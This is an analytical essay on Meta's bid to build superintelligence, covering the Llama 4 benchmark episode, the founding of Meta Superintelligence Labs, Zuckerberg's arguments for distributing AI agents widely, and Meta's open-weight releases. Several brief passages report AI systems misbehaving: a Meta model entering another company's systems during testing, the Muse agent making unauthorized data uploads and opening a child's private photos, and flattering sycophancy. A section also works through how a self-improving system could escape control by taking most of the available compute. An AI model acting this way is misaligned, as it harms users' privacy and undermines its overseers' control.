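# Meta's case for leading the development of superintelligence, and the arguments of its defenders

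## What does Meta claim, and how did it come to claim it?

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced in June 2025 that it would try to build superintelligence, and it has argued ever since that it should be among the first to succeed. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, though it has no agreed formal definition, as Goldman (2025) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. Writers usually place it above artificial general intelligence (AGI), an equally loose term for AI that roughly matches people across a wide range of work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, uses "personal superintelligence" to mean a superintelligent agent that each person directs towards their own goals. He argues that Meta would put such agents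 in the hands of billions of people, while its rivals would use the technology mainly to automate work.

Meta has had an AI research laboratory, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), for more than a decade. From 2023 to 2025 it also released Llama, a family of language models, the kind of AI system that runs a chatbot. Llama came with open weights, which means that Meta published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that other people could download, run and modify the models. Meta tends to call this "open source", although strictly that phrase requires terms that let anyone use, study, change and share a system. Zuckerberg created a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), because Llama had fallen behind, and since June 30, 2025 it has included all of Meta's AI model, product and research teams, including FAIR.

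### Llama 4 and the call to Wang

In April 2025 Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth. In its launch announcement, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, Meta claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Meta also reported a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. That score came from an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, which was different from the model people could download.

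Users complained, and LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons. The experimental version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, which suggested to The Decoder (2025) that Meta had tuned it for the test. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please voters. In Meta's defence, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and Meta had labelled its entry as experimental, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. But Meta left out any notice that the result did not apply to the model it was giving away.

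In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview from the same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Zuckerberg that the released Maverick ranked only 35th on the site. Zuckerberg replied that his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version that would rank near the top, that many benchmarks are easy to game, and that Meta preferred to judge its models by their value to users of its assistant, Meta AI. His complaint about leaderboards is reasonable, but Meta had just advertised its own leaderboard score.

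The benchmark affair was the smaller problem. By the end of June Meta had repeatedly delayed Behemoth, and it still had no reasoning model, one that works through a problem at length before it answers, while OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and two Chinese developers did. Zuckerberg explained that July that the rest of the field had been moving faster, which Siegler treated with some amusement in *Meta’s AI Relativity Theory*. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, was blunter a year later in an interview with Kantrowitz, *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (2026). He said Meta had put every idea it had into Llama 3 and "unwittingly killed the pipeline" of longer-term work that Llama 4 would have needed. Bosworth's account is more believable because it blames Meta. The company was also losing people. The head of its AI research division announced her departure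 days before the Llama 4 launch, as the Associated Press reported in *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025).

Zuckerberg began to ask outsiders for advice, including Alexandr Wang, then in his late twenties and head of Scale AI, a company that prepares the data on which developers train their models. According to Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*, Zuckerberg sent Wang a WhatsApp message, the two talked for about 44 minutes, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Its leading principle was "talent density", the idea that a few exceptional researchers count for more than a large staff. The other was a willingness to start from scratch. The two men told this story themselves eighteen months later in *Muse Wonder*, an episode of the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026) that came out on the day they launched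 a new model, so they probably polished it. But Zuckerberg had given much the same reasons in 2025, in an interview that the newsletter Sources described in *I saw Meta's new AI lab*. He said that Meta had not been on a path to the frontier (the level of the best models in existence) and that he wanted the smallest group able to hold the whole project in their heads.

Meta then invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, and Wang came to Meta as part of the deal. Zuckerberg had also tried to buy Perplexity, an AI search company, and Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, but both companies turned him down.

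### The memo of June 30, 2025

Zuckerberg founded MSL with a memo to staff, which Fortune obtained and printed in full. He made Wang chief AI officer and head of the division, and wrote that Nat Friedman, an investor and former head of the code-sharing site GitHub, would "partner with Alex" to lead it and would run products and applied research. He also named eleven researchers who had just joined or were about to. Seven came from OpenAI, including co-creators of ChatGPT and of OpenAI's reasoning models, and they brought expertise that had been missing from the work on Llama 4. Zuckerberg wrote that work on Llama would continue while a small new group started on the next generation of models, in order "to get to the frontier in the next year or so". Meta released Muse Wonder, the first MSL model it describes as frontier-class, in October 2026, a few months later than he had forecast.

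The shared leadership ended in August 2025, when Wang reorganized MSL into four groups, for research, training, products and infrastructure, whose leaders, including Friedman, would all report to him, according to Fortune (2025). Friedman has kept charge of products. In October 2025, Meta moved the executive in charge of its metaverse project to work under him, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025), and a September 2026 news summary, ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026), gives his title as head of product for MSL. Wang was still running the division in late November 2026. His appointment drew doubts from the start because he is not a computer scientist. A year later, Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) reported that criticism of his experience continued and that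 his team had produced Meta's most credible model so far.

Towards the end of the memo, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta is "uniquely positioned to deliver superintelligence to the world" and gave four reasons, each in one sentence.

His first argument was that Meta's business can support far more compute (the computing power that developers need to train and run models) than "smaller labs" can afford. Goldman put the company's advertising revenue at more than $40 billion a quarter, so the claim holds for smaller labs. It doesn't establish an advantage over Meta's larger rivals. Microsoft and Google were also spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers, and OpenAI had announced plans to invest $500 billion with partners.

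Meta's case also rests on its reach. It has long experience with products that billions of people use, and by its own count more than a billion people a month were already using Meta AI, mostly inside WhatsApp. Bosworth later told Kantrowitz that success takes a model, a product, distribution and a good consumer experience, and that most competitors, including Apple and Google, have only one of these. That is hard to believe, since Google has a leading model and its search engine and phone software reach billions of people.

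The reason most specific to Meta is its lead in AI glasses, which it already sells under the Ray-Ban name. Glasses can give an assistant what the wearer sees and hears. If they replace the phone as people's main device, Meta will have a real advantage, though not in building the model behind the assistant.

Last, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's "company structure" lets it act with more conviction and boldness. He did not explain, but he probably meant that nobody can outvote him. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, shows that holding companies bearing his and his wife's names had about 56.1% of the shareholder votes in October 2026. They had just used those votes to approve a new class of non-voting shares by written consent, on the advice of a committee of independent directors. A chief executive with that much control can commit enormous sums to an uncertain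 project and continue when investors object, even if they are right. Such control is also in tension with the project's stated purpose of spreading power.

### The letter of July 30, 2025

The memo was about Meta's ability to build superintelligence. A month later, Meta published a short public letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, about why anyone outside the company should want Meta to build it.

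Zuckerberg opens by writing that over the last few months Meta has seen "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He calls the improvement slow but undeniable, and concludes that superintelligence is "in sight". His reasoning relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then build better ones again. Asked later what he had seen, Zuckerberg told Sources about an agent built on Llama 4 that had improved parts of Facebook's algorithm, with changes that would have earned a mid-level engineer a promotion. He added that such changes made up a low percentage of all improvements to Facebook and Instagram. The automation is impressive, but the agent was improving a product, not the model it ran on. Zuckerberg himself had explained to Patel in April why improving one need not quickly lead to improving the other, saying that his advertising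 team already had more good ideas than it had the computing power or users to test.

The glimpses were therefore thin evidence that superintelligence was near, but the forecast has held up better than the evidence. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, made with the company's Claude model. Wang, the head of Zuckerberg's laboratory, then wrote that models were "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, quotes the rest of the post, in which Wang found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". Wang was alarmed by the self-improvement that Zuckerberg had presented as a hopeful sign in 2025.

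Zuckerberg argues that if superintelligence is coming, the open question is what people will direct it towards. He says that 90% of people farmed to survive two hundred years ago, and that technology freed most of them to spend more time on science, culture, relationships and enjoying life. He concludes that progress has always come from people pursuing their individual aspirations, and that superintelligence should serve those aspirations directly.

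The example does not fully support the conclusion. Farmers' descendants became free to choose other pursuits because machines took over most of the farm work, and automating valuable work is what Zuckerberg goes on to criticize his rivals for. He could reply that no central authority decided what people would do next and that the good came from their own choices, which seems right. But those people could also sell their labour elsewhere, and it is not obvious that people could still do so when competing with systems that outperform the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The letter does not discuss how people would earn a living.

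Critics at the time mostly objected that Zuckerberg's vision was too small. In *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, Goldman (2025) wrote that he seemed to want superintelligence so that people could make better Instagram videos, and asked whether Meta should at least mention curing cancer. This is a little unfair, because Zuckerberg does mention science and health, and he expects individuals with powerful tools to advance both.

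Mark Zuckerberg is less fair to his competitors. He writes that others in the industry want superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on "a dole of its output". He names nobody, but OpenAI fits the description best. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, to tax companies and land and pay the proceeds to every adult citizen. A hostile reader could call that a dole, though the payments would come partly in company shares, which would make citizens part-owners. Neither document calls for central direction of everyone's affairs, and the charter's stated aim is that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

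The best evidence against the passage comes from Zuckerberg himself. Three months before the letter, he told Patel that all the leading labs were working towards "a world of abundance where everyone has these superhuman tools". In the same interview he said that Meta was building agents to automate its own coding and AI research. The companies do differ in emphasis, and Bosworth describes the difference more soberly. He says Anthropic and increasingly OpenAI sell to businesses "because that's where the money is", while Meta concentrates on consumers. Even this gap has narrowed, since OpenAI released always-on agents for ChatGPT users in early October 2026, less than a month after Meta launched its personal agent, Muse (Polat, 2026, *What Meta Got Right With Muse*).

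Zuckerberg concludes from all this that Meta should build for individuals. He thinks the most useful superintelligence will be one that "knows us deeply", and that people will reach it through devices such as glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears. Goldman observed that this also describes what Meta sells. A company can profit from a good idea, but an assistant that knows so much about its user is also worth a great deal to advertisers.

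One sentence of the letter attracted attention because it qualified Zuckerberg's earlier support for open source. He writes that superintelligence will raise new safety concerns, so Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April he had told Patel, without that reservation, that Meta builds what it wants and then open-sources it for others to use. After the letter, Meta moved away from open releases but later returned to them.

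### Can, should, and good for whom

Zuckerberg ends the letter by citing Meta's resources, its expertise and its will to deliver new technology to billions of people, as though these settled the matter. They bear only on whether Meta can lead the development of superintelligence. He also claims that Meta should lead and that its leading would be good for everybody else, but he doesn't separate these claims from the first.

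Whether Meta can lead depends on money, chips, researchers and finished models, and the answer may change with each release. Whether its lead would benefit others depends on what people could do with their agents, who would set the limits, and whether a company funded by advertising would let an agent serve its user when the user's interests conflict with the company's. In a second letter, in August 2026, Zuckerberg added that superintelligence is safer when many people hold it, which is also a claim about the benefit to others rather than Meta's ability to lead.

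The claim that Meta *should* lead requires a comparison with what would happen otherwise, and the only alternative Zuckerberg's July letter offers is the "dole". He does not consider that another company might distribute personal agents just as widely, or that nobody should be racing to build superintelligence. Wang came closer to considering the second possibility in November 2026, when he called it "lazy thinking" to treat superintelligence as inevitable and safety as the only problem left.

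Meta also doesn't have to build the best model to give people a good one. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that the company already rents models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that most of the value lies in the product. He said Meta still wants its own state-of-the-art model so that it controls its own future and suppliers can't charge it whatever they like. Those are sensible commercial reasons, but a model good enough to fall back on would satisfy them.

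## Why does Meta say superintelligence is safer in everyone's hands?

In his second letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026), Zuckerberg argues that the main danger from superintelligence is that too few people will control it. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was more worried about centralization than about "any of the specific risks others are talking about". He rejects the view that a technology this dangerous is safe only with a few careful developers, and he doesn't understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it.

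His argument has roughly five steps:

1. People's values conflict, and no technology can satisfy opposing values at once.
2. A single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. Safety must therefore come from many agents with competing aims that check one another, as people and institutions do in a democracy.
4. Such checks work only if very many people have a superintelligent agent of their own.
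5. A company that builds for individuals will spread the technology more widely than companies that build for institutions. Meta is that company, so Meta should lead.

People's values do conflict, and Zuckerberg gives a good example of a developer overreaching. He writes that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. But a single system can still serve people well when they disagree. Courts serve people who disagree about almost everything, and some values are widely shared, since almost no one wants a pandemic.

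The bigger gap in Meta's argument is control, which many safety researchers worry about first. A developer may choose good values for a system and still fail to make the system act on them, and giving everyone a copy doesn't solve that. Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, considers this the most worrying part of the letter. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, he objects that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds the technology, while developers struggle to constrain their models even in tests.

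Zuckerberg supports the idea of mutual checks with three thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when wrong. If everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation. One person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any computer system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to fix the weaknesses in their systems. If only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others, whereas an economy in which everyone had it would be more dynamic and share its gains more broadly.

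### Broad but unequal access

All of these compare a monopoly with perfect equality. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, pointed out that Zuckerberg leaves out the case in between, where nearly everyone has access but some people have far more of it. Meta is planning for that case. Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people and, for those who want to pay for more compute, a "dynamic auction mechanism" that will send capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But bids also depend on what people can afford. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* applies this to the lawyers and points out that a large firm could run a more capable agent than its opponent.

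How much this matters depends on the contest. In court, a good free lawyer may be enough, because many people now have none and, past some point, a cleverer lawyer can't change the facts. But in business, a small advantage can win the whole market. Futurism reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, raised a related problem with the 2025 letter. Business owners are part of "everyone", and Adler expects them to use their superintelligence to automate other people's work if they can.

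Zuckerberg answers that compute will always be scarce, so it will make more sense to use it to invent valuable new things than to automate existing jobs. This may turn out to be true, but Meta's own business is evidence against it. Companies automate work when it is profitable, and PPC Land points to Advantage+, Meta's automated system for running advertising campaigns, which does work that media buyers used to do and brings in revenue at an annual rate of more than $75 billion.

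### Attack and defence

Zuckerberg expects defenders to win in cybersecurity, because they will have more compute than criminals and because the many users of open software find and fix its flaws. He thinks superintelligence will eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure. That is plausible in the long run, but until then defenders have to find every flaw, since an attacker needs only one, and then get everyone to install the repairs.

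He partly concedes this. He proposes that labs give the US government unfinished versions of new models so that its engineers can protect critical systems early, and he would consider giving the government a period of advantage in using advanced systems. He also writes that defenders must always have more power and resources than the people they keep in check. This is sensible, but it is a case for a deliberate imbalance in favour of trustworthy institutions, whereas the thought experiment was about everyone having the same thing.

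Biology is a harder case for Zuckerberg's argument because it has no equivalent of a software update. A vaccine has to be designed, tested, manufactured and distributed, while a pathogen spreads by itself. If everyone had the same biological superintelligence, it might help an attacker long before it helped the victims. Zuckerberg urges "additional humility" because there are few precedents to show how likely an attack is. He notes that people have rarely made harmful compounds, though they have been able to for decades, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would rather control dangerous materials than knowledge, and he wants regulators to approve new treatments faster.

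Those are good ideas, and materials may well be the better place for controls. But past attacks may have been rare partly because few people had the skill, and Zuckerberg promises everyone a tutor with "a PhD in every subject". His fallback is to change strategy if harmful examples emerge, though PPC Land observed that he sets no threshold or procedure for doing so. Newton raises the more serious objection that Zuckerberg never explains how he would handle a harm that people cannot learn from and then undo, such as an engineered pandemic. Waiting for examples is a reasonable way to deal with fraud, but the first example of an engineered pandemic could already be a catastrophe.

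### What billions of users would show

Zuckerberg defines alignment as ensuring that agents "share a person's goals and values, not our company's". He accepts that there must be legal and safety boundaries, but Meta will have to set many of these, and its choices will reflect its own values. An agent that faithfully serves a swindler is also aligned by this definition, and Zuckerberg relies on the law and on other people's agents to stop it. Jason Koebler, in 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence*, complained that Zuckerberg ignores such users.

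Zuckerberg then argues in the letter that people won't trust agents that act against their interests. He makes the bold inference that if billions of people are using and scrutinizing these agents, developers "will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". He repeated part of this argument in a September post on X, writing that labs have a strong incentive to align their models because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. Barmann (2026) quoted the post with some scorn in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*.

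He is right about failures that people can see. Users will quickly abandon an assistant that books the wrong flight or sends an embarrassing email, and a developer who wants their business will fix it. But people also adopt products that serve them badly, such as Meta's. Billions of people use its social apps even though, as Newton notes, New Mexico has designated the company a public nuisance over the dangers to children. A critic in Tech Policy Press accuses Meta of sycophancy, or being too willing to tell users what they want to hear, and an agent that flatters its users could be very popular.

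Adoption is also poor evidence that superintelligence would be safe. People would first learn to trust weaker agents, and their good experience would not show how a successor would behave once it could deceive them. Billions of Muse agents would also run on a handful of Meta's models, so a flaw in one model would affect enormous numbers of agents at once, and the agents would be weak checks on one another. Zuckerberg partly recognizes this when he writes that the balance would be better if several frontier labs had models with different values.

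### When a system improves itself

Zuckerberg describes recursive self-improvement as a dilemma. He believes any lab that doesn't devote substantial compute to it will fall behind. But a system that improves itself could become the single dominant superintelligence he wants to prevent, for example, by finding a way to get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt of electricity. He proposes that Meta, other labs and cloud companies build enough compute to stay in the race and still commit the "significant majority" of it to people's own goals. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, had not heard another head of a frontier lab treat the problem as one of allocating capital, and called the plan a proposal to outbuild the race.

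The example undoes the safeguard. Suppose that people get 90% of all compute, which is surely a significant majority, and the self-improving system gets the other 10%. The system then becomes 100 times more efficient and nobody else shares the gain. Measured in the original units, it now has 0.1 × 100 = 10, while everyone else still has 0.9. Its share of effective compute is

10 / (10 + 0.9) ≈ 92%

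which leaves people with about 8%. In general, a system that starts with a fraction *s* of the compute and becomes *g* times more efficient ends up with *sg* / (*sg* + 1 − *s*). From a starting point of 10%, a ninefold gain is enough to give it half. With a hundredfold gain it would reach half from only 1% of the hardware, and to hold it to a tenth, people would have to give it no more than about 0.1%.

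The calculation shows that the reserved share of hardware gives little protection unless efficiency gains spread to everyone else quickly, though 92% is not a forecast, because the hundredfold gain is hypothetical and effective compute isn't the same as power. Zuckerberg says that rivals copy innovations within months. If everyone became 100 times more efficient, the system would be back at 10%. Labs would also have good commercial reasons to use a cheaper method for their customers. But Zuckerberg doesn't commit to sharing such gains by any particular time, and a system that far ahead might use those months to extend its lead.

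He comes close to seeing the problem when he writes that people must direct the significant majority of *intelligence*, which is the right condition. But he asks labs to commit compute, and he doesn't say how large the majority should be or how anyone would verify it. He also suggests that several labs might reach self-improvement at about the same time and check each other. If two systems each started with 5% of the compute and gained a hundredfold, each would have about 46% of the total and people would have only 8%. The systems might restrain each other, but people couldn't force them to.

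Developers could instead agree to slow down. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government for a framework that would make this possible. Newton points out that they included Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a coordinated slowdown, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported. Zuckerberg declined. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he replied that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to go at a safe pace, because it faces liability for harm. He added that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months without calling on everyone else to do the same first.

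That is a fair point about one product, but it fits badly with the letter, where he writes that a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones race ahead. Anyone who believes this has a strong reason not to slow down alone. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued that coordination fails if one party won't comply, but also asked whether the plan had ever been realistic.

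### Who checks Meta?

Some people who share Zuckerberg's goal do not want Meta to lead. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for widely distributed AI for decades, replied to the letter on the day it appeared. Shimabukuro (2026) summarizes his reply in a round-up of reactions written with help from Anthropic's Claude. Goertzel distinguishes a balance of power among a system's users from a balance of power over the system itself. He says that if every agent runs on Meta's infrastructure and under its licences, Meta is distributing access but keeping the power, which he compares to "home ownership in a company town". He adds that Zuckerberg makes exceptions to "everyone", since he supports export controls and privileged access for American defence and intelligence agencies.

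Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important. But in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Lane says that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, and that he hopes for as much competition as possible. Lane and Goertzel have the stronger argument. If safety depends on many centers of power, it is good to have Meta as one of several strong developers, but bad for any of them, including Meta, to pull far ahead. The friendliest response in Shimabukuro's round-up came from Breitbart, which welcomed the letter as a rebuke to Silicon Valley's pessimists.

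Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, opposes the whole project and wants governments to arrange a pause. Shortly before the letter came out, the public learned that a Meta model had entered another company's systems during testing, as other developers' models had. Aguirre asked what made Meta think it, or anyone, could control something far more capable.

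Meta's history also makes people reluctant to take its word. According to Newton, four US states are seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties over failures related to those in New Mexico. Barmann recalled the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users, and critics have long blamed Meta for spreading misinformation. Russell Brandom of TechCrunch, quoted in The Week's *Meta* (2026), thinks the harm from Facebook is a central reason for public anxiety about AI. This record is a good reason to want safeguards that don't rely on trusting Meta. It doesn't prove that Meta will treat Muse's users badly, though, and Meta can point to WhatsApp, where it encrypts messages so that it cannot read them.

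Advertising creates the most direct conflict of interest. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the letter and none of "advertising", although Meta had earned $59.36 billion from advertising in the previous quarter. If someone asks their agent for the best running shoes while a manufacturer is paying Meta to promote a worse pair, the agent should favor the user under Zuckerberg's definition of alignment. But advertisers expect something for their money. Meta also sells paid plans for Muse, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026). Subscriptions would ease the conflict, though probably not for the billions of people who are meant to use the free version.

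Zuckerberg's best answer is his promise of a fully private mode, in which not even Meta could see a user's information or give anyone access to it. This could cost Meta a good deal, because it is hard to target advertising with information that nobody at the company can read. The mode is also harder to build than WhatsApp's encryption, because WhatsApp carries a message from one phone to another, while an agent has to read its user's emails to answer them. Muse does that work in Meta's own cloud, on a virtual machine (a sealed-off portion of a larger computer), according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

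The promise was still unfulfilled when Meta launched Muse for adults in the United States on September 8, 2026. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta called the agent private and secure and said that each person decides how much access it gets. But Chen (2026) reports in *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* that Muse came without its strongest protection, a "Confidential VM" that Meta planned to add later in the year. Until it arrives, people can choose which apps to connect, but they have to trust Meta with what Muse finds there. Chen also reports that internal testing had uncovered unauthorized data uploads and a case in which Muse opened a child's private photos. Companies test products to find such faults, and the ones found here may help explain the delay Zuckerberg mentioned.

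Zuckerberg also promises a check on his own power. He writes that neither he nor anyone else should alone decide how to deploy superintelligence, so Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models and review whether each release meets them. Heath, who considered this a meaningful check, reported that a new board committee would do it. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* also let the board appoint the chief executive. However, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he effectively decides who sits on the board, and Meta can now issue non-voting shares without diluting that majority.

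Zuckerberg has a point when he says that the heads of other frontier labs also have great authority over releases, and he has encouraged them to copy the arrangement. Meta has since released Muse and its frontier model, Muse Wonder. Heath judges the committee by whether it can stop a release when commercial pressure is highest. Outsiders could judge that better if Meta published the criteria and the committee's findings. They would have more reason for confidence if someone Zuckerberg cannot replace also examined the models. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to join a voluntary government review that OpenAI, Google and others already used.

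## Do Meta's open models and research record support its claim?

Open weights can give outsiders a check on Meta that a board committee can't, because anyone with enough hardware can examine the model, alter it and keep using it without Meta's permission. Zuckerberg once made this argument central to his case for Meta, in a July 2024 letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He published it the day Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters.

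Zuckerberg expected AI to develop as Linux had. Linux, a free operating system, displaced proprietary versions of Unix because so many companies could adapt and improve it. With Llama, a hospital could train the model further on its own records without sending them to a supplier, and no supplier could later raise the price or withdraw the model. In a passage that TIME quoted, he wrote that open release would spread the benefits of AI and ensure that "power isn’t concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also thought open models would be safer, since many people could test them and find their faults.

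Zuckerberg was frank about what Meta would gain from releasing Llama openly. Apple's control of the iPhone had allowed it to charge fees and block features that Meta wanted to offer, and he didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. Meta could also afford to give Llama away because it earned its money from advertising, not from selling access to models. This is the most convincing part of the letter because it doesn't rely on Meta being generous. But Meta has less incentive to release its models openly now that it sells subscriptions to Muse and offers closed models to developers.

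Zuckerberg had never promised to open every model. In the spring of 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop releasing its models openly if one became capable of something that made its release irresponsible. His warning in July 2025 that Meta must be "careful" about what it open-sourced was therefore less of a reversal than it seemed.

### From Llama to Muse

In February 2023, Meta offered the first Llama only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked the weights within about a week. Meta allowed most commercial use from Llama 2 onwards. The Llama models gave Meta influence over the wider industry, as Fortune (2026) observed, even while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

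In April 2026, MSL launched its first model, Muse Spark, without releasing its weights. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that this worried developers who had built on Llama. They could keep the Llama models they had already downloaded, which is the protection Zuckerberg had described in 2024. But those models wouldn't improve, and the best newer open models were mostly Chinese.

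Meta returned to open releases in August.

| Model | Date | How Meta offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | Weights, under Meta's own licence |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Weights, under Meta's own licence |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | No weights |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | No weights |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Weights, under a new Muse licence |

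Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single powerful computer, and its Apache licence lets people use it for almost anything. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) compared it with two open models of similar size. Glimmer beat Google's Gemma 4 on most tests. It was also better than Alibaba's Qwen3.6 at choosing among software tools, scoring 75.5 to Qwen's 62.5 on one benchmark, but Qwen was better at operating a computer, scoring 75.6 to Glimmer's 65.9.

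When Meta released Glimmer, it promised to open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, Axios reported. It released that version, Muse Spark Open, on October 15. The model has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), so it takes much less computation to run than its size suggests. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as part of the freedom to run advanced models anywhere, "including at home". Running it at home requires two Apple desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Most people will have to use the model through a hosting company, though they can choose among several and don't have to use Meta.

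### How good is Muse Spark Open?

Muse Spark Open was much better than the previous leading American open models. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) gives the scores from Meta's own comparison. On JobBench, a test of AI agents, Muse Spark Open scored 61.8, compared with 31.1 for Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and 27.2 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

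Muse Spark Open's results against Chinese models are mixed. It scored 76.4 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 2.1, behind Kimi K3's 85 and also behind GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8. It beat all three on MCP-Atlas with a score of 89.2. In that test, a model gets a task in plain language and has to work out which of 220 software tools to use, and in what order. This skill is important for a personal agent, which has to do similar work with its user's calendar, email and shopping.

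Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has followed open models closely for years. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), he called Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin" and thought that it and other new releases had roughly halved the gap with China. He still placed it behind two Chinese models, Kimi K3 (released in July) and GLM 5.3 (August). He expected many people to use it anyway, because Western open models attract far more users than Chinese models of the same size and ability.

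Meta's lead among American developers of open models lasted less than seven weeks. Amazon released Ergo on December 1. In a December 3 comparison, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked it first among US open models, with 323 points on an index of general ability. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open models with 337, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

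Raschka also measures how far behind a model was on the day its weights came out, by counting the days since a closed model first reached the same score. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024. Since Ergo leads the American models, Muse Spark Open can't have more than 323 points, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached by June 9. Muse Spark Open was therefore at least 128 days behind when Meta released it. By this measure, Meta's open models were closer to the frontier in 2024 than they are now.

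Meta no longer opens its best models. When it released the weights of a version based on Muse Spark 1.2, it had already moved on to 1.3, and it kept closed Muse Wonder, a far stronger model it had launched days earlier. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports Wang's statement that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta could answer that Muse Wonder isn't secret because it sells access to the model, but OpenAI and Anthropic can say the same about theirs.

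### Support for open models and support for Meta

Hugging Face, which hosts the weights of most open models, greeted Glimmer as "great news from the OGs of open source LLMs". It also worked with Meta on the launch, so this was partly a partner's announcement, but Meta deserves the praise because Llama did a lot to make downloadable models normal.

The widest statement of support is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed it, among them Meta, the Linux Foundation, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Lambert's Interconnects. The signatories argue that open weights let a business avoid dependence on one supplier, use cheap models where they are good enough, and keep control of its own data. They also argue that competition will keep the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated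 in a few hands". In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read the letter as an attempt to prevent US government limits on open models, and thought the worry about such limits reasonable.

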